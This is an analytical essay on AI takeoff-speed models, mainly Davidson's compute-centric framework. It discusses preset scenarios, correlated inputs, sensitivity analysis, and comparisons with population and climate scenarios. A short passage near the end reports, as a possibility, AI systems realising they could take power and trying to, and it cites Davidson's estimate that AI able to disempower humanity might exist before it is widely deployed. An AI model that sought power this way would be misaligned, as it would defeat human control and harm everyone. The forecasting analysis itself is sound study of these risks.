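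One of the scenario's authors sympathised with people who reject a whole framework, and felt much the same about GATE, but denied that the group's own model assumed a software explosion. Many of the model's simulations didn't contain one, and at least a tenth didn't reach superintelligence before 2100. A sceptic could enter different values and get a probability below 50%.

This is a good answer to the complaint about software explosions, since a sceptic can set the inputs to reflect that view. It doesn't help someone who thinks an input is missing, as the author thought of GATE. Modellers can sometimes fix this by turning an objection into a new input. Davidson's reviewer complained that the version under review had switched off the trade-off between training an AI for longer and giving it more time to think. That trade-off is now the seventh most important input for takeoff speed. GATE's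 three switches address other objections in the same way. But each addition gives users another number to guess, and the AI Futures Model already has 33.

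## How likely is a future with every input at its extreme?

Each input added to a model makes an all-aggressive run less probable. Suppose a model has ten inputs, each set to a value that the truth has only a 5% chance of exceeding. The chance that the truth exceeds all ten values is usually much lower than 5%, because ten unlikely things have to happen together.

A simplified case gives an idea of how much rarer. Suppose that *n* inputs matter equally, that each follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 1, and that the model simply adds them up. The 95th percentile of each input lies 1.645 above its average, so setting them all there puts the total 1.645*n* above its own average. If the inputs are independent, high draws and low draws tend to offset each other, and the total has a standard deviation of only √*n*. The preset is therefore

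1.645*n* / √*n* = 1.645√*n*

standard deviations out. With four inputs that is 3.3 standard deviations, and the chance of a total at least as high is about 1 in 2,000. With ten inputs it is 5.2 standard deviations, and the chance is about 1 in 10 million.

These figures count every combination of inputs that produces such a high total. The chance that all four inputs exceed their 95th percentiles at once is even smaller, 1 in 160,000, but someone who wants to know how soon AI might arrive cares about the total, whichever combination produced it.

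Independence is a strong assumption, and dropping it changes the answer enormously. If every pair of inputs has a correlation of *r*, the preset lies

1.645 × √(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*))

standard deviations out.

| Correlation between inputs | Chance of a total this high, 4 inputs | Chance of a total this high, 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 0.00001% |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 0.09% |
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 1.3% |
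| 0.8 | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the chance never falls below 1%, however many inputs the model has. So whether an all-aggressive preset is reasonable depends mostly on whether its inputs have a common cause. Spending on chips, chip research and software research plausibly has one, since all three rise if investors come to expect AI to be profitable. Investors' enthusiasm is less clearly linked to high returns to software research, which depend on how many good algorithms are left to find.

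Inputs also differ in importance. If one dominates, a result at least as extreme as the preset's is almost as likely as a value at least as extreme as the preset's for that input. In Davidson's slides, takeoff time is the effective FLOP gap divided by the yearly growth of effective compute. Taking logarithms turns the division into a sum, so the simplified case applies. If the gap and growth are independent, and each has a 5% chance of being at least as aggressive as its preset value, the chance of a takeoff of half a year or less is about 1.8%. It would be 1% if the two inputs were equally important.

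The aggressive scenario in "Crunch time" moves four inputs in the same direction. Suppose the inputs are independent and equally important. If each has a 1 in 20 chance of being at least as extreme as its value in the scenario, a combined result at least this extreme has about a 1 in 2,000 chance. If each has a 1 in 5 chance, the combined chance is roughly 1 in 20. johncrox gives no probabilities for the inputs, so either could be true. To build a scenario with a 5% chance from ten equally important inputs, a modeler should set each to about its 70th percentile if they are independent, or its 89th if the correlation between each pair is 0.5.

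### How Davidson drew his inputs

Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis avoids this problem by drawing all the inputs afresh for each run. For most inputs, his sampling rule amounts to choosing a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and converting it into a value. If *c*, *b* and *a* are the conservative, best-guess and aggressive values, the draw is

*c* × (*b*/*c*)^(2*u*) when *u* is below ½

*b* × (*a*/*b*)^(2*u* − 1) when *u* is ½ or more

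This sampling method puts half of the draws on each side of the best guess and none beyond the outer values. For software returns, the conservative value is 0.8, the best guess is 1.25 and the aggressive value is 5. The 95th percentile is 1.25 × 4^0.9, or about 4.35, so the aggressive value is more extreme than the 95th percentile.

The AGI training requirement follows the Bio Anchors distribution instead. Davidson raised the requirement by one order of magnitude, because AGI is a higher bar than the transformative AI that Bio Anchors forecasts. He also cut the probability that training needs more computation than evolution did from 10% to 4%.

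He then made some inputs tend to move together. Open Philanthropy's summary lists the most important correlations:

- If investment grows quickly in one area of AI, it usually grows quickly in the others. This correlation is strong.
- A high training requirement tends to go with a wide FLOP gap. If AGI needs some very expensive kind of training, cheaper methods may still be enough for the first fifth of tasks. This correlation is medium.
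- A low training requirement tends to go with fast investment growth, because spending starts from a lower base. This one is medium too.

All of these make fast inputs occur together and slow inputs occur together, so very short and very long takeoffs both become more common. The effect on dates is less clear. A low training requirement brings full automation forward, but the narrow gap that tends to come with it pushes the date back, so the two effects partly cancel.

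Finally, the program rejects any draw that implies AI can already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research and development. Suppose it draws a training requirement of 1e30 FLOP and a gap of six orders of magnitude. AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks would then need only 1e24 FLOP, less than developers had already used in a single training run. The program keeps the training requirement and redraws the other inputs until the conflict disappears. Davidson didn't redraw the requirement because Bio Anchors had already adjusted its distribution for the fact that transformative AI does not seem close, so redrawing it would have counted the same evidence twice.

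Davidson left open whether his overly strong correlations, which make extreme results more common, outweighed the hard limits on each input, which make them rarer. In the simplified case, the correlations matter more. An input spread evenly between two limits has a standard deviation only about 5% smaller than a bell curve that puts 5% of its probability beyond each limit. Lowering the correlation among ten inputs from 0.5 to 0.2 shrinks the standard deviation of their total by 29%. If Davidson's correlations were too strong by a similar amount, his analysis probably produces too many extreme takeoffs. The hard limits could still matter for an input as influential as the FLOP gap, where they rule out a gap of nine orders of magnitude.

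### Why the best-guess run isn't the median

The analysis gives these takeoff lengths, in years, for the runs that reach full automation by 2100:

| Percentile | All cognitive tasks | Tasks in software and hardware research |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| 99th | 28 | 30.7 |

Takeoff is longer for research tasks than for the wider economy because AI research may be much easier to automate than other work. In runs where research is much easier to automate, AI already does most research tasks by the time it can do a fifth of tasks in the wider economy. Takeoff in the wider economy therefore starts when AI is already speeding up research.

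With Davidson's middle assumption about timelines, takeoff takes 0.4 years in the aggressive run and 27 years in the conservative run. Between 1% and 10% of the Monte Carlo runs are at least as fast as the aggressive run, and slightly more than 1% are at least as slow as the conservative one. These shares are much closer to the 1.3% in the simplified case with correlated inputs than to 1 in 10 million. The comparison is rough because the Monte Carlo analysis includes very low and very high training requirements, which the middle assumption excludes, so some of its runs can be more extreme than either preset.

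Even the best-guess run has a longer takeoff, at five years, than roughly two thirds of the runs, judging by the percentiles on either side of it in the table. Davidson gives two reasons. The program rejects draws that combine a low training requirement with a wide gap, which lowers the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff to about four years. The possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work then lowers the median takeoff to about three years.

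A central preset can miss the median even if the program rejects nothing. On a logarithmic scale, the aggressive value for software returns is about three times as far from the best guess as the conservative value. Suppose two independent inputs have this shape, with half of each input's draws spread evenly over the 3 units above its central value and half over the 1 unit below. Each input is equally likely to be high or low, but their sum is above the central total two times out of three, because when one is high and the other low, the high one is usually further from its central value. So the central run can be slower than most of the others even when every best guess is right.

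One drawback of basing a story on the median row is that it doesn't describe a single run. Davidson also reports growth rates two years before full automation. At the median, software efficiency and FLOP per dollar both double in 1.2 years, and world output doubles in 2.4 years. He calculated each median separately, so the run with the median software growth is generally not the run with the median output growth. A story that combined these numbers might match none of the 10,000 runs.

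A preset avoids this because all its numbers come from a single simulation, but it has no assigned probability. A good compromise would be to pick an actual Monte Carlo run near the percentile of interest. The copy of the report on Coefficient Giving's website has a chart that plots the date of full automation against the length of takeoff across the analysis. A writer could choose a run from the fast edge, the middle or the slow edge of such a chart.

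### What changing one input at a time misses

The playground's ranking of inputs has a related weakness, because it tests each input with all the others at their best guesses. The answer can depend heavily on where the others are. Davidson's simple division, with the figures from his slides, is enough to see this:

| Yearly growth of effective compute | Takeoff with a gap of 1 OOM | Takeoff with a gap of 8 OOMs | Difference |
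|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 OOMs | 2 years | 16 years | 14 years |
| 1.3 OOMs | 0.8 years | 6.2 years | 5.4 years |
| 2 OOMs | 0.5 years | 4 years | 3.5 years |

Holding growth at its middle value gives only the 5.4-year takeoff in the middle row. Changing growth alone, with the gap at 3.5 orders of magnitude, never gives a takeoff longer than seven years. Someone who ran both tests would see no sign that the same inputs can produce a 16-year takeoff.

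The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* called this kind of test misleading when one input's effect depends on the default values of the others. The reviewer suggested measuring each input's average effect over all the values the other inputs might take, and also calculating how strongly each input correlates with takeoff length or the date of AGI across the Monte Carlo runs. The reviewer wanted both calculations for pairs of inputs too, which would reveal combinations that matter more together than separately.

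Averaging and correlation measure different things. In Davidson's draws, a low training requirement tends to come with a narrow gap and fast investment, so a correlation for the requirement would include part of their effect. That is useful for deciding which evidence to look for, since learning that the requirement is low is also a reason to expect a narrow gap. Someone who wants to know what would happen if only the requirement fell needs the average effect. Calculating the correlations would take little extra work, because Epoch AI had already done the 10,000 runs.

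Statisticians have made the same complaint about models in many fields. Saltelli and Annoni's *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) offers a geometric proof that changing one input at a time is inefficient. Rescale every input so that its range runs from −1 to 1. With two inputs, the possible combinations fill a square, with three a cube, and with ten a ten-dimensional cube. A one-at-a-time test starts at the centre and moves only straight towards the faces, so it never leaves the largest ball that fits inside. That ball fills 79% of the square and 52% of the cube, but in ten dimensions it fills only

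π⁵ / (5! × 2¹⁰) ≈ 0.25%

*Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (Saltelli, UABDivulga, 2016) puts the share of the input space left unexplored by varying one input at a time at 99.75% for a model with ten inputs. This figure understates the unexplored share because it counts the whole ball that fits inside the input space as explored, while the method tests only points along a few lines within that ball.

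The aggressive and conservative presets lie at corners of the cube, √*n* times as far from the centre as the middle of a face. This is the same √*n* that made the all-aggressive total so improbable. A ten-dimensional cube has 1,024 corners, and the presets cover only two of them, so adding them to a one-at-a-time test explores little more of the space.

The geometry alone doesn't prove that a model behaves unusually when several inputs are extreme. Saltelli accepts that changing one input at a time works for a linear model, where each input has the same effect whatever the others are. The method fails when inputs interact, and Saltelli gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only at a particular combination of settings. The takeoff model is far from linear, since even its simplest version divides one input by another.

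Saltelli's preferred alternative spreads the runs as evenly as possible over all the combinations and then divides up the variation in the results. For an input *X* and a result *Y*, the share that *X* explains by itself is

Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) / Var(*Y*)

where E[*Y* | *X*] is the average result for a given value of *X*, taken over the other inputs. This turns the reviewer's first suggestion into a percentage. If the inputs are independent and their shares add up to less than 100%, interactions account for the rest.

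Many other sensitivity analyses share Epoch AI's failure to vary inputs together. Saltelli reported that about 96% of those published in 2014 had this flaw. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) later reviewed highly cited papers in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* and found it in 42% of them. Davidson's report does better than most of these because its takeoff percentiles come from runs in which all the inputs vary, and only its ranking of inputs depends on the weaker method.

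### High, medium and low populations

Demographers have argued about presets for decades. Official population forecasts usually come in high, medium and low variants, with the medium one treated as the most likely. In *Stochastic population forecasts for the United States* (1994), Ronald Lee and Shripad Tuljapurkar proposed replacing the outer variants with probabilities. They forecast the population up to 2065 using statistical models fitted to American birth and death rates since 1900. Their average forecast for the total population was close to the Census Bureau's medium projection, and the bounds of their 95% interval were close to its high and low projections.

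A pair of variants can't represent the uncertainty in every quantity at once. Suppose the high variant has 20% more people of working age than the medium one and 20% more people over 65. The ratio of old people to workers is then the same in both. A government that used the variants to plan its pensions would conclude that this ratio is certain, although the size of each group is uncertain. Lee (2004), in *Quantifying Our Ignorance*, discusses probabilistic forecasts of both population and public budgets. Davidson's narrow gap is similarly extreme for the length of takeoff but not for its date.

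Lutz and Goldstein add that many high and low variants reflect only uncertainty about fertility. They credit medium variants with "impressive accuracy", so their complaint is about how the high and low variants convey uncertainty.

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) contains both kinds of projection, which makes it possible to compare them. In its high variant, women in every country have half a child more than in the medium variant from 2034 onwards, and in the low variant half a child fewer. Death rates and migration stay at their medium values. For the probabilistic projection, the United Nations simulates 2,000 possible futures for each country, with fertility, life expectancy and migration all varying. *Population Projections by Country to 2100*, a compilation of the results, gives these totals for the world in 2100:

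| | Low end | Medium | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and high variants | 6.99 billion | 10.18 billion | 14.40 billion |
| 95% interval | 9.05 billion | 10.18 billion | 11.44 billion |

The variants span a range three times as wide as the 95% interval, even though they change only fertility. If the probabilistic results followed a bell curve, the high variant would be about seven standard deviations above the medium one, and the low variant about five below. Half a child more per woman might be quite plausible in any single country. The variants are so extreme because they shift fertility by the same amount, in the same direction, in all 237 countries and areas for most of a century.

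As with AI presets, the result depends on correlation. The United Nations assumes fertility in two countries is more likely to move together if they share a border, lie in the same region or had the same colonial ruler after 1945. Stronger links would widen the interval. The interval may be too narrow because it leaves out some sources of uncertainty, such as errors in the count of today's population, but probably not by a factor of three.

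Sampling from experts' ranges can understate uncertainty. *Random Scenario Forecasts Versus Stochastic Forecasts* (Tuljapurkar, Lee and Li, 2004) compared this approach with models fitted to historical data for population forecasts. In the simplest expert-based method, the forecaster draws a final birth or death rate from a distribution based on expert opinion, and the forecast rate moves smoothly towards it. When the ranges came from official scenarios, this method produced much less variation than the data-based models, especially for fertility, and its intervals tended to widen more slowly over time. Later versions of the method reduced some of these differences.

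Davidson's procedure resembles the simplest version, since he chose the ranges by judgement and each run keeps the same draws throughout. If experts underestimate uncertainty about AI as they did about birth rates, his takeoff percentiles are too close together, which would offset the effect of his overly strong correlations. Demographers could check experts against a century of records, but there are no records of earlier AI takeoffs, so Davidson had no data-based model to compare with his own.

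Despite the criticism, the United Nations still publishes 13 fixed scenarios alongside its intervals, and in 2024 it added three about births to teenagers. One sets fertility below the age of 18 to zero. This is improbable as a forecast, but useful to a government considering a policy against child marriage.

The fixed scenarios also make it possible to divide future population growth among its causes. The United Nations does this with three hypothetical worlds:

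- World A has no migration, but fertility and death rates follow the medium projection.
- World B also has no migration, and fertility moves immediately to the level at which each generation replaces itself.
- World C is the same as B, except that death rates stay as they are today.

The total change in population is then

(medium − A) + (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − today)

The terms are the effects of migration, fertility, mortality and the present age structure, and they add up exactly because A, B and C cancel. The age structure matters because a young population keeps growing for a while even at replacement fertility. An all-aggressive AI preset can't be broken down this way because it changes every input at once. A modeller could get a similar breakdown by moving from the best guess to the aggressive preset one input at a time, keeping each change. If the inputs interact, though, the size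 of each effect will depend on the order in which they are changed.

Variants also survive because they suit the people who use them. Sanderson, Scherbov and colleagues observe in *Conditional Probabilistic Population Forecasting* that policy makers often prefer to think in terms of alternatives rather than distributions. Conditional forecasts offer both by giving the probabilities that apply if a stated condition holds. For example, to describe a world in which AGI is easy to train, a modeller could keep only those of Davidson's runs with a training requirement below 1e32 FLOP and report the spread of takeoff lengths among them. The share of runs kept would be the scenario's probability, which no preset provides.

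## Different futures, or one future at different speeds?

Even a probable aggressive run adds nothing to a set of scenarios if it is just the central run sped up, because a writer who narrates both tells the same story with different dates. To check for this, the writer can multiply every interval between events in one run by the same number and compare the result with the other run. If the events, their order and the intervals all match, the two runs differ only in speed.

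The aggressive and central scenarios in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* come close to passing this time-stretching test, since johncrox describes the aggressive one as the central one "generally accelerated by 1-2 years". The conservative scenario is different because it is an "AI winter" in which companies spend much less than recent trends suggest. Each leading developer spends at most a few billion dollars a year on training hardware, and the computation used in the largest training runs grows only a thousandfold between GPT-4's release in 2023 and 2035. It grew about a hundredfold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

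The author mentions that another conservative scenario could combine higher spending with a wider FLOP gap. Both versions could reach full automation in the same year, so the date alone doesn't distinguish them, but the world would look very different in 2030. In one, companies have lost interest in AI, and in the other they are spending heavily on a problem that is harder than they expected.

### Stretching a toy model

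Davidson's toy model of takeoff is simple enough to apply the test exactly. In that model, *x* is the distance still to go, and AI's help makes the speed 1/*x*. A more general version sets the speed at *v*/*x*^*a*, where *v* is the speed without AI's help and *a* is how strongly that help accelerates progress. Crossing the final fraction *f* then takes

∫₀ᶠ (*x*^*a*/*v*) d*x* = *f*^(*a* + 1) / ((*a* + 1)*v*)

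Davidson's version has *a* = 1 and *v* = 1. Doubling *v* halves every interval and changes nothing else, so two runs with the same *a* always pass the test. Changing *a* alters the shape of takeoff, because the second half of the distance takes (1/2)^(*a* + 1) of the total time, whatever *v* is.

| *a* | Share of time spent on the second half | Share spent on the last tenth | Last tenth of a five-year takeoff |
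|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 35% | 3% | 8 weeks |
| 1 | 25% | 1% | 18 days |
| 2 | 12.5% | 0.1% | 2 days |

When *a* is negative, progress slows towards the end, as it would if the last tasks were much harder than the rest. At −1 or below, takeoff never finishes, and stretching the timeline cannot make it finish.

The same comparison works for the real presets. In the toy model, AI's help shortens takeoff by a factor of (*a* + 1)/*f*^*a*, with *f* equal to 0.8 because takeoff begins when AI can do 20% of tasks. In the appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report*, AI's help cuts takeoff from 14 years to 5 in the best-guess run and from 46.5 years to 27 in the conservative run. These reductions correspond to *a* values of about 1.2 and 0.5, respectively.

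The conservative run therefore differs from the best-guess run in shape as well as speed. By this estimate, it spends about nine of its 27 years going from 60% of tasks to all of them, while the best-guess run stretched to 27 years would spend six. Progress would speed up less towards the end of the conservative run. The published times for the aggressive run are too heavily rounded to give a precise value of *a*, but it appears to be between 0.6 and 1.1, so this run could be almost the same as the best-guess run at twelve times the speed.

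This comparison probably understates how sudden the end of takeoff is under every preset. In the toy model, progress can at most double in speed between two years and one year before the end, however large *a* is. In Open Philanthropy's published Monte Carlo analysis, the median doubling time for software efficiency falls from 1.2 years to 0.2 over that same year, a sixfold acceleration. AI may fully automate AI research before it can do every task in the wider economy, so software can take off before the official end of takeoff.

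### Doubling times as a test of suddenness

Paul Christiano's definition of slow takeoff leads to a similar test for economic growth, based on the ratio between one doubling time of world output and the next. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2 and then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Multiplying all the times by ten would leave the ratios unchanged, so they measure suddenness separately from speed.

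Davidson calls a takeoff fast if a ratio reaches 4 and slow if the ratios stay at 2 or below. He expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 during the transition, followed by ratios slightly below 2, and thought there was more than a 20% chance of a ratio above 8. He compared these with historical estimates by David Roodman, an economic researcher, in which world output was doubling about every 539 years around 1500, every 223 years by 1820, every 83 by 1870 and every 33 by 1913. The ratios between these successive doubling times are all between 2 and 3, and none since then has exceeded 2.

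An AI takeoff with ratios between 2 and 3 would therefore have roughly the same shape as the growth of the industrial revolution, but would happen much faster. An economic historian might find the comparison useful, but the two would feel different to the people living through them.

Every run of the takeoff model starts from the present economy, in which output doubles roughly every 20 to 25 years, and this limits how far anyone can stretch a run. In a shorter takeoff, growth has to accelerate from that starting point in less time, which tends to make the ratios larger. This is probably part of why fewer of Davidson's runs met Christiano's definition of slow when he lowered the training requirement.

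According to *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, the model has a one-year delay between designing a chip and producing it. In a five-month takeoff, chips designed by AI would arrive after the takeoff had ended. In a 27-year takeoff, AI could help design many generations of chips, each speeding up work on the next. The aggressive run therefore has to depend more on better software and on using a larger share of existing chips.

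### Sooner or more sudden

The effective FLOP gap fails the test more clearly, because it moves the date and the length of takeoff in opposite directions. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson estimates that if the AGI training requirement stays the same, making takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by about three years.

Suppose a best-guess run has a five-year takeoff that ends with full automation in 2040. Narrowing the gap until takeoff lasts three years would move full automation to 2043. Takeoff would then start, with AI that can do 20% of tasks, in 2040 instead of 2035. The period before takeoff would grow by five years while takeoff would shrink by two, so multiplying the whole timeline by a single factor could not turn one run into the other.

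A narrower gap means the earlier stages of automation need more effective compute, so AI starts helping with research later and investors wake up later. Investors wake up when AI can do 6% of tasks. With a training requirement of 1e36 FLOP, that takes about 5e30 effective FLOP if the gap is four OOMs, and about 450 times as much if the gap is two.

This link between early and late stages can also produce odd results. Suppose someone thinks the hardest tasks are a thousand times harder than Davidson thought, but that AI able to do a fifth of tasks still needs 1e32 FLOP. They would enter a requirement of 1e39 FLOP and a gap of seven OOMs. The model would then lower the wake-up threshold about tenfold, making the first tasks easier in response to evidence that the last ones are harder, only because of the shape of the curve in the code.

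Davidson's comparison with Bio Anchors hides the reversed effect because the training requirement rises from row to row along with the gap. The row with the widest gap also has the latest date, so anyone who looked only at the gap and the date would conclude that a wide gap delays AGI. In fact the higher requirement causes the delay, and the wider gap makes it smaller. (The summary also lists the model's lead over Bio Anchors in the last row as eight years, although the two dates are twelve years apart, so one of these figures is probably a slip.)

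Early AGI goes with a fast takeoff if AGI turns out to be easy to train, and with a slow takeoff if the difficulty of AGI is held fixed. A label like "aggressive" doesn't indicate which case applies.

The trade-off depends on changing the gap while holding everything else fixed. Whatever makes the last tasks hard might also make AI less useful in research, for example if both require long experience that nobody has recorded. Takeoff could then be slower and AGI later. Davidson's result shows the effect of the gap in his equations, so evidence for a slow takeoff is not necessarily evidence for an early AGI.

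Because of the reversed effect, the all-conservative preset also misses some of the futures in which AGI arrives latest. Davidson thought that AGI would probably stay out of reach until 2060 only if the training requirement was high and the gap was narrow, so that weaker AI couldn't help much along the way. A preset designed for a slow takeoff has a wide gap.

### The nine-run grid

Epoch AI's code can separate the two meanings of "aggressive". One command produces nine runs, combining conservative, best-guess and aggressive choices with short, medium and long timelines. A separate sheet supplies the training requirement and the FLOP gap, the two inputs that most strongly link the date with the length of takeoff. The other inputs use the usual conservative, best-guess and aggressive values.

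The grid includes combinations that a single row of three presets leaves out. One is a fast takeoff on a long timeline, in which AI does little for decades and then takes over most mental work within a few years. Another is a slow takeoff on a short timeline, in which AI soon does a fifth of the world's mental work but needs many years to take over the rest. A government that expected the slow takeoff would see the problem coming, but during the decades before the fast one, it might stop looking.

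These two corners are not equally believable. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson reports that he found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years unless training AGI required at least 1e38 FLOP. He explains that once AI could do a fifth of mental work, investment would surge and AI would speed up research. If ten more years of such rapid progress still didn't produce AGI, it must have been very hard to train.

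This result is useful because it implies that one kind of future requires an assumption many people reject. But it is only as reliable as the model's account of what holds AI back. If the last tasks need training data that companies can't easily collect, takeoff could be slow even with a low computing requirement. Investors might also lose patience halfway and slow it further. The model has no input for data, and it assumes that investors never lose interest once they have woken up to AI.

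### What the presets change in kind

The returns to software research can make a larger difference than speed, because they determine whether software can keep accelerating without new chips once AI does all the research. If the returns are *r*, each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, and twice as many AI researchers do the work. It therefore takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

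times as long as the one before. Davidson thought the first doubling after AGI would take a month or less. With a month for the first doubling, his three values for *r* give very different results:

| Returns to software research | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (conservative) | 19% longer | 25 months |
| 1.25 (best guess) | 13% shorter | 6 months |
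| 5 (aggressive) | 43% shorter | 2.3 months |

Stretching time can't turn growing intervals into shrinking ones. With the conservative value, software progress gradually slows, while with the other two it becomes a "software-only singularity", Davidson's name for a software explosion. But the best guess of 1.25 is close to the threshold, and the calculation leaves out duplicated research and the chips that experiments need. Either could push it to the other side.

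Davidson put the chance of a temporary software-only singularity at about 65%. He listed several things that could prevent one, including costly experiments and training runs that take months to repeat. A very low training requirement for AGI could also prevent one. With his best-guess inputs, there would be enough computation to run about 10 trillion AGIs by the time somebody trained the first one. If training AGI took less than 1e28 FLOP, it might arrive before there were enough chips to run many copies, and research wouldn't speed up much. An input that looks aggressive because it brings AGI forward could therefore prevent the singularity.

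Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses a later model, where the extent of such an explosion depends partly on how much software can still improve. Two explosions could begin at the same speed, but one could end after a tenfold gain in efficiency and the other after a millionfold gain.

In the standard Monte Carlo analysis, somewhere between 10% and 20% of runs don't reach full automation by 2100. Some of these may only be slow and would finish later, in 2110 for example. Others might never finish, because the takeoff model limits how efficient chips and software can become and how much of world output can go to AI, which could keep a high enough training requirement out of reach. The published takeoff lengths leave out all the runs that don't finish by 2100, so people who look only at those lengths won't see that full automation might never happen.

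### Events outside the runs

The model runs leave out many of the events that would make futures feel different. The takeoff model can estimate when AI does 30% of research or when its total mental output exceeds that of 10 billion people, but it doesn't model when an AI first understands that it is an AI in training, or whether AI systems do what their developers want.

The answer to that last question could reverse the order of events. If AI does what people want, Davidson expects its effect on the economy to lag behind its abilities, because firms, regulators and workers would slow its adoption. If it doesn't, its effect could grow more suddenly than its abilities, once AI systems realised they could take power and tried to. Both outcomes are consistent with the same preset and the same curves.

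Davidson gave about a 15% chance that AI able to disempower humanity will exist while AI still adds less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy. Automating about 6% of mental work would add that much. He expected AI to be capable of more than 60% of such work, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity, so this would happen mainly if companies left capable AI unused. For example, a developer might use its chips to build better AI instead of selling what it has. The public would then see little economic change before the danger arrived, whereas in the more likely future it would see a great deal. The model can't show this difference because it assumes companies deploy AI without delay.

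It also rules out sudden jumps. Davidson put the chance of a substantial jump near human-level ability at about 6%, where "substantial" means more than ten years' worth of progress at the previous rate happening at once.

### How climate researchers built scenario families

Climate researchers also had to turn a few numbers into distinct futures, and they started from causes. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, published four storylines about the coming century. They differed on whether the world would become more integrated or more regional, and on whether it would put economic growth or the environment first. Six modelling teams turned these storylines into 40 emissions scenarios, and the IPCC didn't assign probabilities to any of them.

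The storyline with fast growth and global integration shows why this helps. In one version the world kept relying on fossil fuels, and in another it moved to other energy sources. Economic growth was similar in both but emissions were very different, so slowing down the first version would not produce the second.

The shared socioeconomic pathways later replaced these storylines. There are five, including a world that turns to sustainable development, one divided by regional rivalry and one that grows rich on fossil fuels. Researchers arranged them by how hard it would be to cut emissions and to adapt to a warmer climate. People could adapt fairly easily in both the sustainable and fossil-fuelled worlds, which are wealthy and well educated, but cutting emissions would be much harder in the fossil-fuelled one. ASCENT (2026), an American research programme on aviation and the environment, describes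 how working groups combined socioeconomic storylines with climate simulations in the IPCC's latest full assessment.

Several teams ran each pathway through their own models. Differences between models on the same pathway come mostly from their equations, while differences between pathways in the same model come from the storylines. Davidson's three presets all use one set of equations, so they allow comparisons only within that set.

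An AI version of this could group scenarios into families by what holds progress back. In one family investors might lose interest, in another training data might run out, and in a third governments might restrict large training runs. The takeoff model could represent the first fairly well through its growth rates. The other two would need new equations, just as GATE's switches add mechanisms instead of only changing numbers. Each family could then have its own fast and slow runs, which would make the labels easier to interpret.

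Storylines also have drawbacks. People have to choose a handful from countless possibilities, and a vivid one can seem likelier than it is. The dispute over RCP8.5 shows that building scenarios from causes doesn't stop people from treating one of them as a forecast. People also agree less about which causes matter for AI than for climate, so a set of four or five scenario families might leave out the one that turns out to matter most.

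### What speed changes by itself

The best defence of ordinary presets is that speed alone can create a different future, even if the modelled events happen in the same order. Passing laws, holding elections and forming alliances take time, and a faster takeoff doesn't shorten them. The test can only show that two runs are alike in the quantities the model tracks.

The slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* list the disadvantages of a faster takeoff. Researchers would have less time to study AI systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are still safe to work with. Fewer companies and governments would notice what was coming, because there would be fewer early demonstrations of what AI could do. Fewer minor accidents would mean less agreement about the risks and worse coordination. One group could more easily gain a large lead over the rest.

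Takeoff speed affects how concentrated power becomes. The *Takeoff speeds report* argues that a faster takeoff gives AI progress less time to spread around the world. If a rival needs a year to copy the leading developer's methods, the leader's advantage depends on how long the takeoff lasts. In a 27-year takeoff, a one-year lead is a commercial advantage, since it might cover only a small part of the distance from 20% to full automation. In a five-month takeoff, the same lead might be a military advantage, because the leader could reach full automation before the rival had copied the methods it started with.

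The speed of takeoff would also change how firms behave. Reorganising a business so that AI can do part of each job typically takes decades, according to Davidson. In a slow takeoff, many firms would have time for this, and workers would spend years in partly automated jobs. In a fast one, most firms wouldn't finish reorganising before AI could do the whole job. A long period of partial automation, which matters a great deal for wages and politics, could therefore be almost absent from the aggressive future, even though the model still passes through every percentage of automation.

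The defence therefore works if the writer adds these slower processes to the story, but not if they copy the central story with earlier dates, so that the same laws pass and the same firms adapt in a tenth of the time.

With the training requirement fixed, a wider gap slows takeoff, giving governments two more years between the first widely useful AI and full automation, but full automation arrives three years sooner. The slower takeoff is better if most useful safety work has to wait for AI systems that resemble the dangerous ones, while the faster takeoff leaves more time for safety work if it can start now and mainly needs many years of basic research.

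## What happened between 2023 and 2026

The takeoff model's runs begin in 2022, so anyone can now compare their first few years with what happened. Some of its variables, such as the computation used in the largest training run, have close counterparts in published data, but others have almost none. Davidson concedes in the *Takeoff speeds report* that nobody can yet directly measure most of his indicators of AI ability, including the share of tasks that AI could readily automate.

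### Effective compute outgrew the playground

The effective compute of the largest training run initially grows about 2.5-fold a year under the playground's original inputs. The "Crunch time" update replaced this rate with trend data that Epoch AI had published by early 2025. Physical computation was growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, for a combined growth of roughly twelvefold a year.

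Starting from 3e24 FLOP in mid-2022, effective compute would reach about 3e25 FLOP by the end of 2024 if it grew 2.5-fold a year, the playground's rate, and about 1.5e27 if it grew twelvefold a year. Meta used about 3e25 physical FLOP to train its language model Llama 3.1, released in 2024. The playground's rate is therefore consistent with that run only if algorithms had not improved since 2022.

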